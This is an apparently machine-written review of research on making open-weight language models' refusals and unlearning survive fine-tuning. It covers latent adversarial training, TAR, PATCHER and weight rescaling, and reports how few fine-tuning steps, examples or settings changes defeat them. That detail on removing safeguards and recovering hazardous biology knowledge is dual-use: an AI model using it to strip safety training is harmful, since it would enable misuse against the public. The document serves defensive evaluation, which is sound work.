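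They found a similar pattern in models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, and one method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12 per cent, the same as for a model that had never seen a twist in its original training. They then trained both models to write twists.

| Training steps | Twists seen originally, then suppressed | Twists never seen originally |
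|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models looked the same at the start, but the first had an advantage for hundreds of steps. This is evidence that an old route reopened. The counting experiments support the same interpretation, though counting letters and writing children's stories are very different from refusing harmful requests in a model with billions of weights.

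Sheshadri and colleagues cite this work among their reasons for developing LAT. If LAT removes the circuitry behind a behaviour, as they hope, it matters much less which blocks a fine-tuner trains, because the capability is missing whichever ones they choose. If LAT instead produces a sturdier wrapper around that circuitry, a fine-tuner can either weaken the wrapper or change the blocks after it.

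### Perturbing every layer and every token

A developer could respond by letting the adversary perturb activations after every block and at every token, including those of the answer. Changing a block's weights amounts to adding vectors after it, so the adversary could then act wherever such a change does. Only the output matrix would remain, and the developer could cover that by also perturbing the model's final scores for the next token, so that the change could no longer go around the training.

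Even if the training covers the place where the weight change acts, the change may still be too large for the model to withstand. If the adversary in the example may shift the refusal score itself by up to 2, it can lower the score from 3 to 1, and the model still refuses. The fine-tuning step lowered the score by 4, which is twice the largest shift covered by the training.

Covering more places may also force the developer to use a smaller bound at each. Suppose the adversary can add a vector of length 0.5 at each of four layers, and later blocks pass the vectors on unchanged. If the vectors all point the same way, they add up to a length of 2. At 32 layers, the total could reach 16, and the developer would have to reduce the bound at each layer to 0.0625 to keep it at 2. The T-Vaccine experiments are consistent with this, since perturbing fewer layers under one shared bound protected the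 model better.

The last layers are difficult for another reason. Only a rescaling and the output matrix come between the last block and the choice of a word, so a moderately large perturbation there can replace one word with another. A model that learned to ignore such perturbations would also have trouble using differences between activations to choose words.

Perturbing the answer's tokens requires changing the training, because the adversary and the model train on different answers, and a perturbation that fits one text does not fit the other. The developer could add the same vector at every token of either text, as a change to a bias would, but most fine-tuning adds a different vector at each token.

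The search would also become larger. With activations of 4,096 entries, an adversary that perturbs a 100-token prompt at four trained layers chooses about 1.6 million numbers. If it perturbs the prompt and a 200-token answer at 32 layers, it chooses about 39 million. One backward pass gives the gradient for all these numbers, so each search step would take about as long for the same text. But storing the perturbations would take 24 times as much memory, and the search may need more steps to come close to the worst case.

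### Testing which blocks the change goes through

A developer can test whether fine-tuning gets around the trained layers of a particular model. The test needs two versions of the model, one trained with LAT and one with the same refusal training but no latent perturbations. If the LAT version also trained against embedding attacks, the comparison version should too. For the published layer choices on a 32-block model, the developer fine-tunes copies of both versions on the same data and lets only one group of blocks change in each run:

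- blocks 1 to 8, which come before the first trained layer's activations;
- blocks 9 to 30, which lie between trained layers;
- blocks 31 and 32 and the output matrix, which come after the last trained layer.

For each run, the developer records how many steps and examples it takes to halve the refusal rate, how harmful a separate judge rates the answers, and how much utility the model loses. If LAT helps when fine-tuning changes the early or middle blocks but makes no difference when it changes only the last ones, its protection does not extend past the last trained layer. If LAT helps in every run, it has done something more general, such as widening the margin before the model complies or removing part of the capability. If it makes no difference in any run, the robustness to activation shifts has not carried over to these weight changes.

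Testing a version without LAT is essential. The larger OLMo model never had LAT, yet it kept refusing 71 to 78 per cent of harmful requests when only its last two layers could change. A developer who tested only a LAT version of that model could credit LAT with resistance that was already there. The groups of blocks also differ in size, so comparing the two versions under the same restriction is more informative than comparing the groups with each other.

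The developer should also fine-tune both versions without restriction, because a route that exists may not be the one fine-tuning normally takes. In the unrestricted runs on Llama 3.1, restoring the activations after the sixteenth block brought most refusals back, so most of the damage passed through activations of the kind that LAT trains on. But if LAT makes that route harder to use, fine-tuning may rely on the last blocks instead, as it did when Lee and colleagues froze the earlier layers.

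Their method of restoring activations can show whether this has happened. The developer restores the LAT model's original activations at layer 30, at every token, and then runs the fine-tuned blocks 31 and 32. If the model still complies, changes after the last trained layer are enough to end refusal. If it refuses, the developer can repeat the test but restore activations only at the prompt's tokens. If the model then complies, it has lost its refusal at least partly through the answer's tokens, where the adversary never added a vector.

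## Fine-tuning tests of latent-trained models

In at least four papers, researchers fine-tuned models that had undergone latent adversarial training (LAT) and measured how much of the unwanted behaviour or knowledge came back. The results range from a moderate benefit to no visible benefit. Stephen Casper, who helped develop LAT, co-wrote all four, so they are not fully independent of each other.

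### What a sound test needs

A LAT model that still refuses after fine-tuning is weak evidence on its own, because the fine-tuning may have been too mild or too badly configured to undo any safeguard. A test that could settle the question needs:

- the same model with the same safety training but no latent perturbations, as a baseline;
- a search over fine-tuning settings, run separately for each model;
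- a limit on how much utility the fine-tuned model may lose;
- several budgets of steps and examples;
- a score that takes account of how far the safeguard had moved the model in the first place;
- an attack on the activations of the same models.

Testers have to search for fine-tuning settings separately on the baseline and the LAT model, because LAT changes the weights and the step size that works best on the baseline may not work best on the LAT model. A tester who reuses the baseline's settings could mistake a badly chosen step size for robustness.

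The limit on utility matters because fine-tuning can severely reduce a model's capabilities. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without this limit, full fine-tuning cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model may comply with harmful requests, but its answers are unlikely to be much use.

For unlearning, the usual score is the share of the gap that fine-tuning recovers:

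share recovered = (score after fine-tuning − score before) / (score of the original model − score before)

If the original model answers 70 per cent of the questions correctly, the unlearned model 30 per cent and the fine-tuned model 50 per cent, fine-tuning has recovered half of the lost accuracy.

Attacking a LAT model's activations tests whether the training made it robust to perturbations. Without this test, a failure under fine-tuning could mean either that the robustness did not carry over or that the model never had it.

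### Relearning from two examples

Sheshadri and colleagues tested relearning on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used two unlearning methods to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology and cyberattacks. Gradient ascent trains the model to give a low probability to the texts it should forget. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for those texts at one layer toward a fixed random vector and keeps the activations for other texts near their original values. They ran each method with and without a latent adversary, which perturbed the activations to make the model predict the forgotten texts again.

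They then trained each unlearned model on only two of the forgotten texts for up to 20 steps, and kept its highest score from three checks during training. On average, this recovered 74.7 per cent of the gap for the models without LAT and 59.9 per cent for the models with it, so LAT only partly protected the unlearning.

The benefit is also uncertain. After relearning, the RMU models answered 50.3 per cent of the biology questions correctly without LAT and 43.0 per cent with it. These are averages over three training runs, with standard errors of 5.8 and 7.4 points, so the 7.3-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 9.4 points. However, the LAT models scored lower for both methods and both subjects, which makes the benefit less likely to be due to chance alone.

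This test uses the right baseline and checks utility. Adding LAT to RMU lowered scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval, a benchmark of exam questions. But the test used one fine-tuning method and one very small budget, so we can't infer from it how many more steps or examples would have closed the remaining gap.

Sheshadri and colleagues did not fine-tune the models they had trained to refuse harmful requests, so their paper contains no evidence about whether the stronger refusals survive a change to the weights.

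### The same models under activation and weight attacks

Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU alone and RMU with LAT. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published model, for a total of 65. They then ran 11 attacks on each model.

Five of the attacks used prompts. Two changed activations within an L2 bound, one at the embeddings and the other at layer 5. The other four changed the weights. One deleted the least important weights, one fine-tuned the model on unrelated text, and two fine-tuned it on biology texts, one with LoRA and the other by updating all the weights.

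The activation attacks, unlike the adversary in LAT, used a single perturbation for all the questions. If the score rises under this perturbation, the model probably still has the knowledge, because one fixed vector can hardly force the right answers to many different questions.

RMU alone lowered the biology score from 70 to 26 per cent, and the best of the six activation and weight attacks raised it to 57 per cent. With LAT added, the score was 32 per cent before the attacks and 64 per cent after the best one. The best attack therefore recovered about 70 per cent of the lost points without LAT and 84 per cent with it, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues found the opposite. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 34 per cent without LAT and 39 per cent with it.

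These figures are the best results from six attacks, but fine-tuning alone came close. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method that preserved utility. The scores after fine-tuning were therefore at least 56 per cent for RMU and at least 62 per cent for RMU with LAT, both within two points of the best attack.

The fine-tuning was light, with limits of 16 steps and 128 examples given in the main text, although the appendix lists runs of up to 50 steps on 400 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The activation attacks needed 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the model, while the fine-tuning runs needed at most 16 of each by the paper's count.

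Only TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, withstood the attacks, scoring 36 per cent after the best one. But it also ruined the model's fluency, lowering its score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational answers, from 0.78 to 0.12. Without the utility measurements, TAR would have looked like the best of the eight safeguards.

### How the attacks group together

Che and colleagues also asked whether the attacks expose the same weaknesses. They made a table with the 65 models as rows and the 11 attacks as columns, where each entry was the number of points the attack added to the model's biology score. They gave more weight to models that had unlearned the subject without losing utility.

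They then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the combination of columns that varies most from row to row, then the combination that varies most among those unrelated to the first, and so on. If every model regained exactly twice as many points under one attack as under another, a single component would describe both attacks completely, and we could predict a model's result under one from its result under the other.

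In the first component, LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology texts stand apart from all the other attacks, including perturbations of the embeddings and of layer 5. The correlations between attacks fit this. Models that did badly under activation attacks also tended to do badly under prompt attacks, while LoRA and full fine-tuning were less similar to each other than the prompt attacks were to the activation attacks. Robustness to activation perturbations is therefore some guide to robustness to new prompts, but probably a poor guide to robustness to fine-tuning on the forgotten subject.

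Fine-tuning on unrelated text gave different results, which resembled those of the simpler prompt attacks. This fits the argument that LAT is most likely to help when the fine-tuning is mild and on a different subject.

However, the first three components together explain 89 per cent of the variation, and Che and colleagues suggest that the different attacks exploit a model through related mechanisms. If so, robustness to one attack should be some evidence of robustness to the others. But describing a model this way takes three numbers, and a test under activation perturbations gives only one measurement. One of the three numbers could be roughly the model's susceptibility to adversarial fine-tuning.

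Neither the separation of the attacks nor the figure of 89 per cent deserves much weight.

 

Che and colleagues centred the columns but do not mention rescaling them. Without rescaling, the attacks whose results vary most have the most influence, and adversarial fine-tuning had the largest effects. The 65 rows are also far from independent, since 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs.

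The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. A model that withstands strong fine-tuning will therefore probably withstand prompts too. The reverse does not hold for RMU, against which the best prompt attack reached 34 per cent but fine-tuning reached at least 56.

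Che and colleagues repeated the test on nine published versions of Llama 3, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. These included the LAT model from Sheshadri and colleagues and their control model, which had refusal training alone. Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 64 examples broke the refusals of all eight safety-trained models. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the models' results under prompts and under tampering, but they had only nine models to compare.

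### Refusals under a full search

Hossain and colleagues ran the most thorough search. TamperBench covers 21 open-weight models and nine attacks, eight that fine-tune the model and one that perturbs its embeddings. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings, with up to 1,024 steps and 1,350 examples. They discarded every result in which the model lost more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score and kept the most harmful of the rest. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

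Five of the 21 models were published versions of Llama 3 with additional safety training, one of which had LAT. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it. The original Llama 3 chat model scored 0.88 under its most effective attack and averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks. Hossain and colleagues report partial improvements for two of the five safety-trained versions, neither of which is the LAT model. After malicious tampering, the LAT model refused roughly one harmful request in ten, about as many as the original chat model.

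The original chat model is not an ideal baseline, because the LAT model had also received extra refusal training and training against embedding attacks. But these additions should have made the LAT model look better than LAT alone would have. If the combined training gave no visible protection, LAT alone probably gave little.

The embedding attack did comparatively little to models with 7 or 8 billion weights, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful data produced average scores of 0.81 and 0.82 over all 21 models. This looks like tolerance of shifted activations but not of changed weights, though the tolerance cannot be attributed to LAT because models of this size without LAT also tolerated the embedding attack. Hossain and colleagues also used only one fixed configuration for the embedding attack, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. A search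 over configurations might have found a stronger attack.

TamperBench also independently tests T-Vaccine, which perturbs activations in selected layers during safety training. Its version of T-Vaccine reproduced the published result on Llama 2. After fine-tuning with 10 per cent harmful data, 7 per cent of answers were harmful, compared with 15 per cent in the original paper. Hossain and colleagues then applied the same method to Llama 3 and ran the full search. The average score after malicious attacks was at least 0.70, and the model's MMLU-Pro score had fallen from about 0.4 to about 0.08 before any attack. T-Vaccine failed this harder test, though part of the failure may come from settings that did not suit the new model.

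Hossain and colleagues repeated the LoRA attack with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data to find out whether safeguards fail only against strong attacks. They tested Booster and a variant of TAR, which both train against simulated fine-tuning, but did not test LAT. They tuned each method's settings against the weakened attack, then searched for the best attack again.

Under this weaker attack, Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3. The TAR variant cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama 3 chat model. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both methods scored at least 0.82. A safeguard that works against a small attack budget can therefore fail against a larger one. LAT may follow the same pattern, but a full-strength test can't show whether it does.

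### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) compared safeguards added after training with filtering the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous subject. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them they first removed documents that mentioned dual-use biology. The stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 per cent in the final phase. The milder filter used a small classifier in the final phase to restore documents that the blocklist had caught by mistake.

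For comparison, the unfiltered model received one of two safeguards. The first, circuit breaking, trains a model to make its activations on harmful text perpendicular to their original direction while keeping its activations on other text unchanged. The second was circuit breaking with LAT, in which the adversary attacked six layers spread through the model and took four search steps for each training step.

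The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology text, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times better than the safeguards added after training. They found that circuit breaking worked about equally well overall with and without LAT, though the version with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better. We would expect this if training on perturbed activations mainly helps against unusual activations that a prompt can cause.

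The result for filtered models is also evidence against the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind a behaviour. Training on 300 million tokens was not enough to teach a filtered model knowledge it had never had. If LAT had removed the knowledge in the unlearning experiments, restoring it should have taken a similar amount of training, but two texts or a few dozen steps restored most of it.

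The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The unfiltered model also answered only about half of the biology questions correctly, which is closer to chance than Llama 3's score. A developer cannot make refusals permanent by leaving documents out of the training data, because filtering works on knowledge and refusal is a way of responding.

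### Why the studies disagree

The two studies that tested RMU appear to conflict less in their actual scores than in the share of the gap that fine-tuning recovered, which LAT reduced on Zephyr and increased on Llama 3. The table includes the comparison that Che and colleagues made on Llama 3 and two of the four combinations that Sheshadri and colleagues tested on Zephyr, one for each unlearning method. All scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

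| Model, method and subject | LAT | Original model | After unlearning | After attack | Points regained | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, gradient ascent, biology | No | 62.5 | 37.4 | 63.0 | 25.6 | 102% |
| Zephyr, gradient ascent, biology | Yes | 62.5 | 26.9 | 55.4 | 28.5 | 80% |
| Zephyr, RMU, cyberattacks | No | 43.2 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 45% |
| Zephyr, RMU, cyberattacks | Yes | 43.2 | 24.4 | 31.0 | 6.6 | 35% |
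| Llama 3, RMU, biology | No | 70 | 26 | 57 | 31 | 70% |
| Llama 3, RMU, biology | Yes | 70 | 32 | 64 | 32 | 84% |

In all three comparisons, the models regained about as many points with LAT as without it. The shares differ because the starting scores differ. On Zephyr, LAT made the unlearning deeper, so a similar gain left the model further from its original score. On Llama 3, the LAT version had unlearned less.

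This suggests that LAT affected how far the unlearning went more than how fast fine-tuning reversed it. But the Zephyr figures could also mean that LAT slowed the recovery. If scores recover quickly at first and then level off near their original values, a model that starts lower should regain more points in the same number of steps, so regaining only the same number would be a sign of slower recovery. Scores at a single budget are not enough to tell which reading is right.

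RMU's lower starting point on Llama 3 depends partly on which version of each model Che and colleagues chose. They picked the version with the highest unlearning score, which subtracts the loss in utility from the drop in biology knowledge and divides by the largest possible drop, 45 points. RMU lost 44 points of biology knowledge and 6 points of utility, so its score is (44 − 6) / 45, or 0.84. RMU with LAT lost 38 points and 5 points, which gives 0.73. Another version of the LAT model might have started lower but lost more utility, and a comparison between versions that started with equal biology knowledge could have come out differently. They also list the same RMU settings with and without LAT, so the LAT version may have needed its own tuning.

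The safeguards also differ. Deeper unlearning can mean that a fine-tuner has more knowledge to restore, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. This makes it less surprising that TamperBench found no benefit from LAT for refusals. Circuit breaking already changes the model's activations on harmful text, so LAT may have little to add.

The results depend on attack strength. An attack with two examples and 20 steps can reveal a difference between models, but that difference may vanish with a few more steps. A search over 40 configurations with up to 1,024 steps gives most models nearly the same high score, which would hide a 50-step delay even if LAT had caused one.

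The choice of grader can also create or remove a difference of this size. Hossain and colleagues scored the same answers with two automatic graders. Under the first, one of the five safety-trained models, trained with a method called CRL, scored 0.85 after malicious attacks, the same as the original chat model. Under the second, it scored 0.70 and the original scored 0.76. With only the second grader, they could have reported a modest benefit. On multiple-choice tests, a model can sometimes pick the right option without knowing the subject, so O'Brien and colleagues built special sets of questions to reduce this problem.

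### Telling a real delay from a weak test

The best evidence of a delay would be curves for the LAT model and the baseline showing the highest harmfulness score that a search can find at each number of fine-tuning steps. For example, if the baseline reached a score of 0.5 after 20 steps and the LAT model reached it after 60, LAT would have tripled the number of steps needed to reach that score. If the two curves met at 200 steps, LAT's protection would end there.

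The tester should then widen the search. Suppose that trying 80 configurations instead of 40 lowers the LAT model's threshold from 60 steps to 25 but leaves the baseline's at 20. Most of the apparent delay then came from a search that suited the baseline better. If neither threshold moves, the delay is probably real. Repeating the runs with new random seeds shows whether it is larger than the noise.

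Independent testing matters for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside tests found that the best safeguards resist several hundred. Developers usually know which attacks their method handles and have little reason to spend weeks looking for one that defeats it.

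The value of a delay depends on who does the fine-tuning. Raising the threshold from 20 steps to 60 barely hinders an attacker who can run 1,000 steps, but it might preserve a model's refusals when a company fine-tunes it for 50 steps on data with a few harmful examples.

Sheshadri and colleagues have already published their LAT version of Llama 3 and a control with refusal training alone, and TamperBench supplies the attacks, the search and the limit on utility for this test. To separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding attacks, a tester would also need a model trained against embedding attacks only.

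## Training against weight changes directly

A developer who expects others to fine-tune a model can train it against changes to its weights. The training can make the model behave well at all nearby weights, or it can simulate harmful fine-tuning and teach the model to refuse afterwards. The developer can also rescale the weights so that further training barely works.

### A ball around the weights

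In LAT, the adversary adds a vector to the activations. It can add one to the weights instead:

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(θ + δ) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here L is the average loss over the training examples, and ρ is the longest weight change allowed. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced a version of this in 2020 under the name adversarial weight perturbation. They wanted image classifiers to resist altered images, so the weight changes were only a means to that end. In 2025, Fan, Jia and colleagues applied the idea to unlearning, with the aim of making relearning harder. Each training step of their sharpness-aware unlearning works as follows:

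1. Compute the gradient of the unlearning loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises this loss fastest, which is toward recovering the knowledge.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to the original weights and use the second gradient to lower the loss.

This takes two gradients per step instead of one, so it roughly doubles the computation for the unlearning loss.

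For a single activation, a ball of weights amounts to a ball of activations. Take one weight matrix with input h, and limit the change ΔW to a Frobenius norm of ρ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The output shifts by ΔW h, which has length at most ρ‖h‖. The adversary can also reach every shift v up to that length, by choosing

ΔW = v hᵀ / ‖h‖²

which has norm ‖v‖ / ‖h‖. The weight ball therefore allows exactly the shifts in an activation ball of radius ρ‖h‖ at the matrix's output.

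For example, let h be (3, 4), which has length 5, and let ρ be 0.2. The adversary can then cause any shift of length up to 1. To get the shift (0, 1), it chooses a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (0.12, 0.16), whose norm is 0.2.

The two balls differ once there are several activations. The same ΔW does nothing to a second activation (4, −3), because 0.12 × 4 − 0.16 × 3 is zero. Shifting both activations by 1 would take a norm of about 0.28, so an adversary confined to the weight ball can shift both by at most 0.71. With a hundred activations of this length, all at right angles, it could shift each by only 0.1. The adversary in LAT has a separate limit for each prompt, so it could shift every activation by the full ε.

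The weight ball covers more in other respects. A weight change acts on the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's, and a ball over all the weights includes every block and the output matrix. Fine-tuning that keeps the model's architecture therefore changes only weights that the adversary could also change during training. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δθ and ‖Δθ‖ is at most ρ, the adversary could have chosen δ = Δθ, so the fine-tuned model's loss is no higher than the worst case in the ball. The conditions on the search and the prompts are the same as for LAT.

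The limit on length is hard to meet because tiny changes to billions of weights add up to a long vector. If fine-tuning moves each of 8 billion weights by 0.00001, the whole change has a length of 0.00001 × √(8 billion), or about 0.9. Training with a ρ of 0.1 would not cover it. Raising ρ is also difficult because a single gradient step finds the worst point in the ball only if the loss is nearly linear across it.

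Some training lowers the safety loss only on average across nearby weights. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu and colleagues start with a model that has had ordinary safety training. They compare its safety loss when random noise is added to the weights with its loss when the same noise is subtracted, then move the weights in the direction that gave the lower loss. They focus on the layers where noise does the most damage, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, one step narrows the gap between the average loss under noise and the loss without it. The method is meant to protect against noise and the rounding errors that come from storing weights at lower precision.

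Fine-tuning differs from random weight changes because it moves the weights in a chosen direction. In a model with 8 billion weights, a random change of length 1 typically moves the weights only about 0.00001 along any direction picked beforehand. A model can therefore be robust to almost all random changes of a given length and still fail under a fine-tuning run of the same length.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, compared sharpness-aware unlearning with the same method without sharpness-awareness. They fine-tuned both versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the forgotten biology, with three runs at each of five step sizes, and counted the steps until the score passed 60 per cent. At the step size that recovered the knowledge fastest, the plain version took 40 steps on average and the sharpness-aware version took 43. Among the step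 sizes where both versions reached 60 per cent, the largest gap was 46 steps for the plain version against 63 for the sharpness-aware one, and the plain version's results varied by about 25 steps between runs. At one step size, neither version reached 60 per cent in 510 steps, and the sharpness-aware version ended 5 points lower. Training against weight changes within a small ball may delay relearning slightly, but in this test the delay made little practical difference.

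### Simulating the fine-tuner

A developer can also run the attack during training. Tampering attack resistance, or TAR, does this with two nested loops. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has a safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, the safeguard is an unlearning method similar to RMU. The inner loop then copies the weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for a number of steps, with settings drawn from a list of simulated attackers. The outer loop measures how harmful the copy has become and updates the original weights so that the next copy will be less harmful. As Kuo and colleagues write it for refusal training, the objective is:

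average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model still assigns higher probability to refusals than to harmful answers. L_retain, weighted by λ, preserves utility by combining the ordinary loss on harmless text with a penalty for moving the residual stream away from its original values.

The inner loop makes the gradient hard to compute because the attacked weights depend on θ through every simulated step, so the exact gradient requires second derivatives at each one. The usual shortcut treats the total weight change from the attack as a fixed vector δ and uses the gradient at θ + δ. If a model has a single weight and each attack step multiplies it by 0.9, the exact gradient is 0.9 times the shortcut's after one step and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, times the shortcut's after ten. In a real model the two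 gradients can also point in different directions.

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They reported that the safeguards on dangerous knowledge resisted up to 5,000 steps in tests against 28 attackers.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) repeated such tests on the published TAR model and on a model protected by RepNoise. RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text toward random noise at each layer. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples.

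Qi and colleagues tested each safeguard against fine-tuning, the kind of attack it was meant to resist. For RepNoise, they used the original model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the fine-tuning examples. The original test had a fixed order and no other randomness, so it could show only one outcome. When they repeated the test with random orders, some runs defeated the safeguard, and the same happened with TAR. Results also changed greatly when they used a different implementation of the same fine-tuning, slightly altered its settings, or slightly changed the format of the test prompts. Any of these changes could make a safeguard fail after it had been reported as resistant.

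They also found that unlearned models often keep the knowledge in a form that is easy to recover, and that scores on the usual multiple-choice test are sometimes unrelated to whether the model has lost it. They still think such safeguards may make an attack harder in some cases.

Later tests mostly agree with them. Besides the loss of fluency that Che and colleagues measured and the failure at full attack strength in TamperBench, TAR did poorly in the relearning test by Rosati and colleagues. At one step size, it scored 31 per cent after 510 steps. At the other four, its score exceeded 60 per cent within 66 to 126 steps on average. Testing only the first step size would have made TAR look very durable.

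TAR did last longer than most of the safeguards in that comparison. RMU, for example, failed after as few as 23 steps. The model O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data lasted at least 126 steps, far fewer than the 10,000 it had withstood in its developers' tests. However, the original Llama model started at only 48 per cent and passed 60 per cent in as few as 10 steps, so some of the gain may come from learning the subject or the style of the test rather than recovering what unlearning had suppressed.

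### Longer simulated attacks

TAR runs a fresh simulated attack for every update of the original weights, so training against long attacks takes a lot of compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs longer attacks and uses each one many times.

In each of 15 rounds, PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful answers for 300 steps and records the total weight change δ. It then makes 1,000 updates to the original weights, each lowering this loss:

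α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests, and α is 0.5, so the model learns to refuse both before and after the attack. The 15,000 training updates use 4,500 attack steps in total. Running a fresh 300-step attack for every update would take 4.5 million steps.

The case for longer attacks comes from a bound on the error in the shortcut gradient, relative to the length of the exact one. For small step sizes η, the bound is approximately:

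error ≤ η × [ M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train) ]

T_test is the number of steps the real attacker takes, and T_train is the number simulated, which the bound assumes is no larger than T_test. M₋ and M₊ measure the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Suppose ηM₋ and ηM₊G are both 0.0005 and the attacker takes 1,000 steps. Simulating 50 steps gives a bound of 0.975, 300 steps gives 0.85, and 1,000 steps gives 0.5. Longer simulations shrink only the second term, while the first grows with the length of the real attack. The bound also assumes that the real attacker uses the same data and step size as the simulated one.

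PATCHER's developers compared it with other methods on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. They fine-tuned every weight for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. The last three columns give the percentage of harmful requests from three benchmarks that the fine-tuned model fully carried out.

| Safety training before release | Hours | Memory (GB) | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
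| Ordinary refusal training | 1.00 | 35 | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| Vaccine | 1.33 | 36 | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

PATCHER cut the rates by 67.5, 53.4 and 54.8 per cent compared with ordinary refusal training, the next best method. Vaccine, which trains against activation perturbations, did worse than ordinary refusal training under full fine-tuning. The TAR result is less informative because PATCHER's developers shortened TAR's training to 250 outer steps to match the other methods' budgets.

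A second version of PATCHER runs the attack and the defence at the same time on separate processors. It takes 1.55 hours but needs 91 GB of memory. Using each attack vector for fewer updates takes more computation but protects better. With 200 updates per vector, the AdvBench rate was 8.8 per cent.

These gains depend heavily on the grader. In the main comparison, which used one language model as the grader, the average rate over the three benchmarks was 51 per cent for ordinary refusal training and 21 per cent for PATCHER. When four other graders scored answers from the same experiment, the rates were 14 to 22 per cent for ordinary refusal training and 10 to 17 per cent for PATCHER. PATCHER did better under every grader, but under these four it lowered the rate by only about a quarter. The size of its advantage is therefore uncertain, and its developers ran all these tests.

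The developers also tried attacks unlike the simulated ones. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, raised the success rate to 45 per cent in one case. A different fine-tuning objective raised it above 40 per cent, and one LoRA run raised it above 60 per cent. On Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the success rate on AdvBench after fine-tuning was 56.4 per cent, well below the 90.7 per cent for ordinary refusal training.

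Resistance to weight changes can also hinder harmless fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on school mathematics with LoRA, PATCHER's model solved 16.6 to 20.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 29.6 per cent after full fine-tuning. A developer whose customers mostly use LoRA should test PATCHER on their tasks before adopting it.

### Slowing the fine-tuner down

A safeguard could also make fine-tuning towards harmful behaviour very slow without making it impossible. Rosati and colleagues consider three ways of doing this. A developer could put the model in a region of weights that training cannot leave, but such regions are rare and finding them is computationally intractable. They could move the model far from the weights that the fine-tuner wants, but a pretrained model is already close to them. The remaining option is to raise the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes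 as the weights change.

High curvature forces small steps. If the loss has a curvature of 10,000 along one weight and 1 along another, a step size above 0.0002 makes the first weight overshoot further with each step, and training diverges. At 0.0001, the first weight settles in one step, but the second covers only 0.01 per cent of its remaining distance per step and needs about 6,900 steps to get halfway. Even for the fastest method that uses only gradients, the theoretical number of steps grows with the square root of the largest curvature.

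Their method, spectral deformation, raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. It applies the rescaling that turns weights of 1 and 1 into 100 and 0.01:

1. Choose a few weight matrices, five in most of the experiments.
2. Split each matrix into directions and the factors by which it stretches them, known as its singular values.
3. Multiply the 25 largest factors by a large number, such as 10,000.
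4. Insert a new layer that divides the same directions by that number.

If an input of 1 is multiplied by two weights of 1, the curvature along the second weight is 1. Rescaling the weights to 10,000 and 0.0001 keeps the output the same but raises that curvature to 10,000², or 100 million. The rescaling runs once and takes under 15 seconds on a model with 20 billion weights. Benchmark scores changed by about a point at most.

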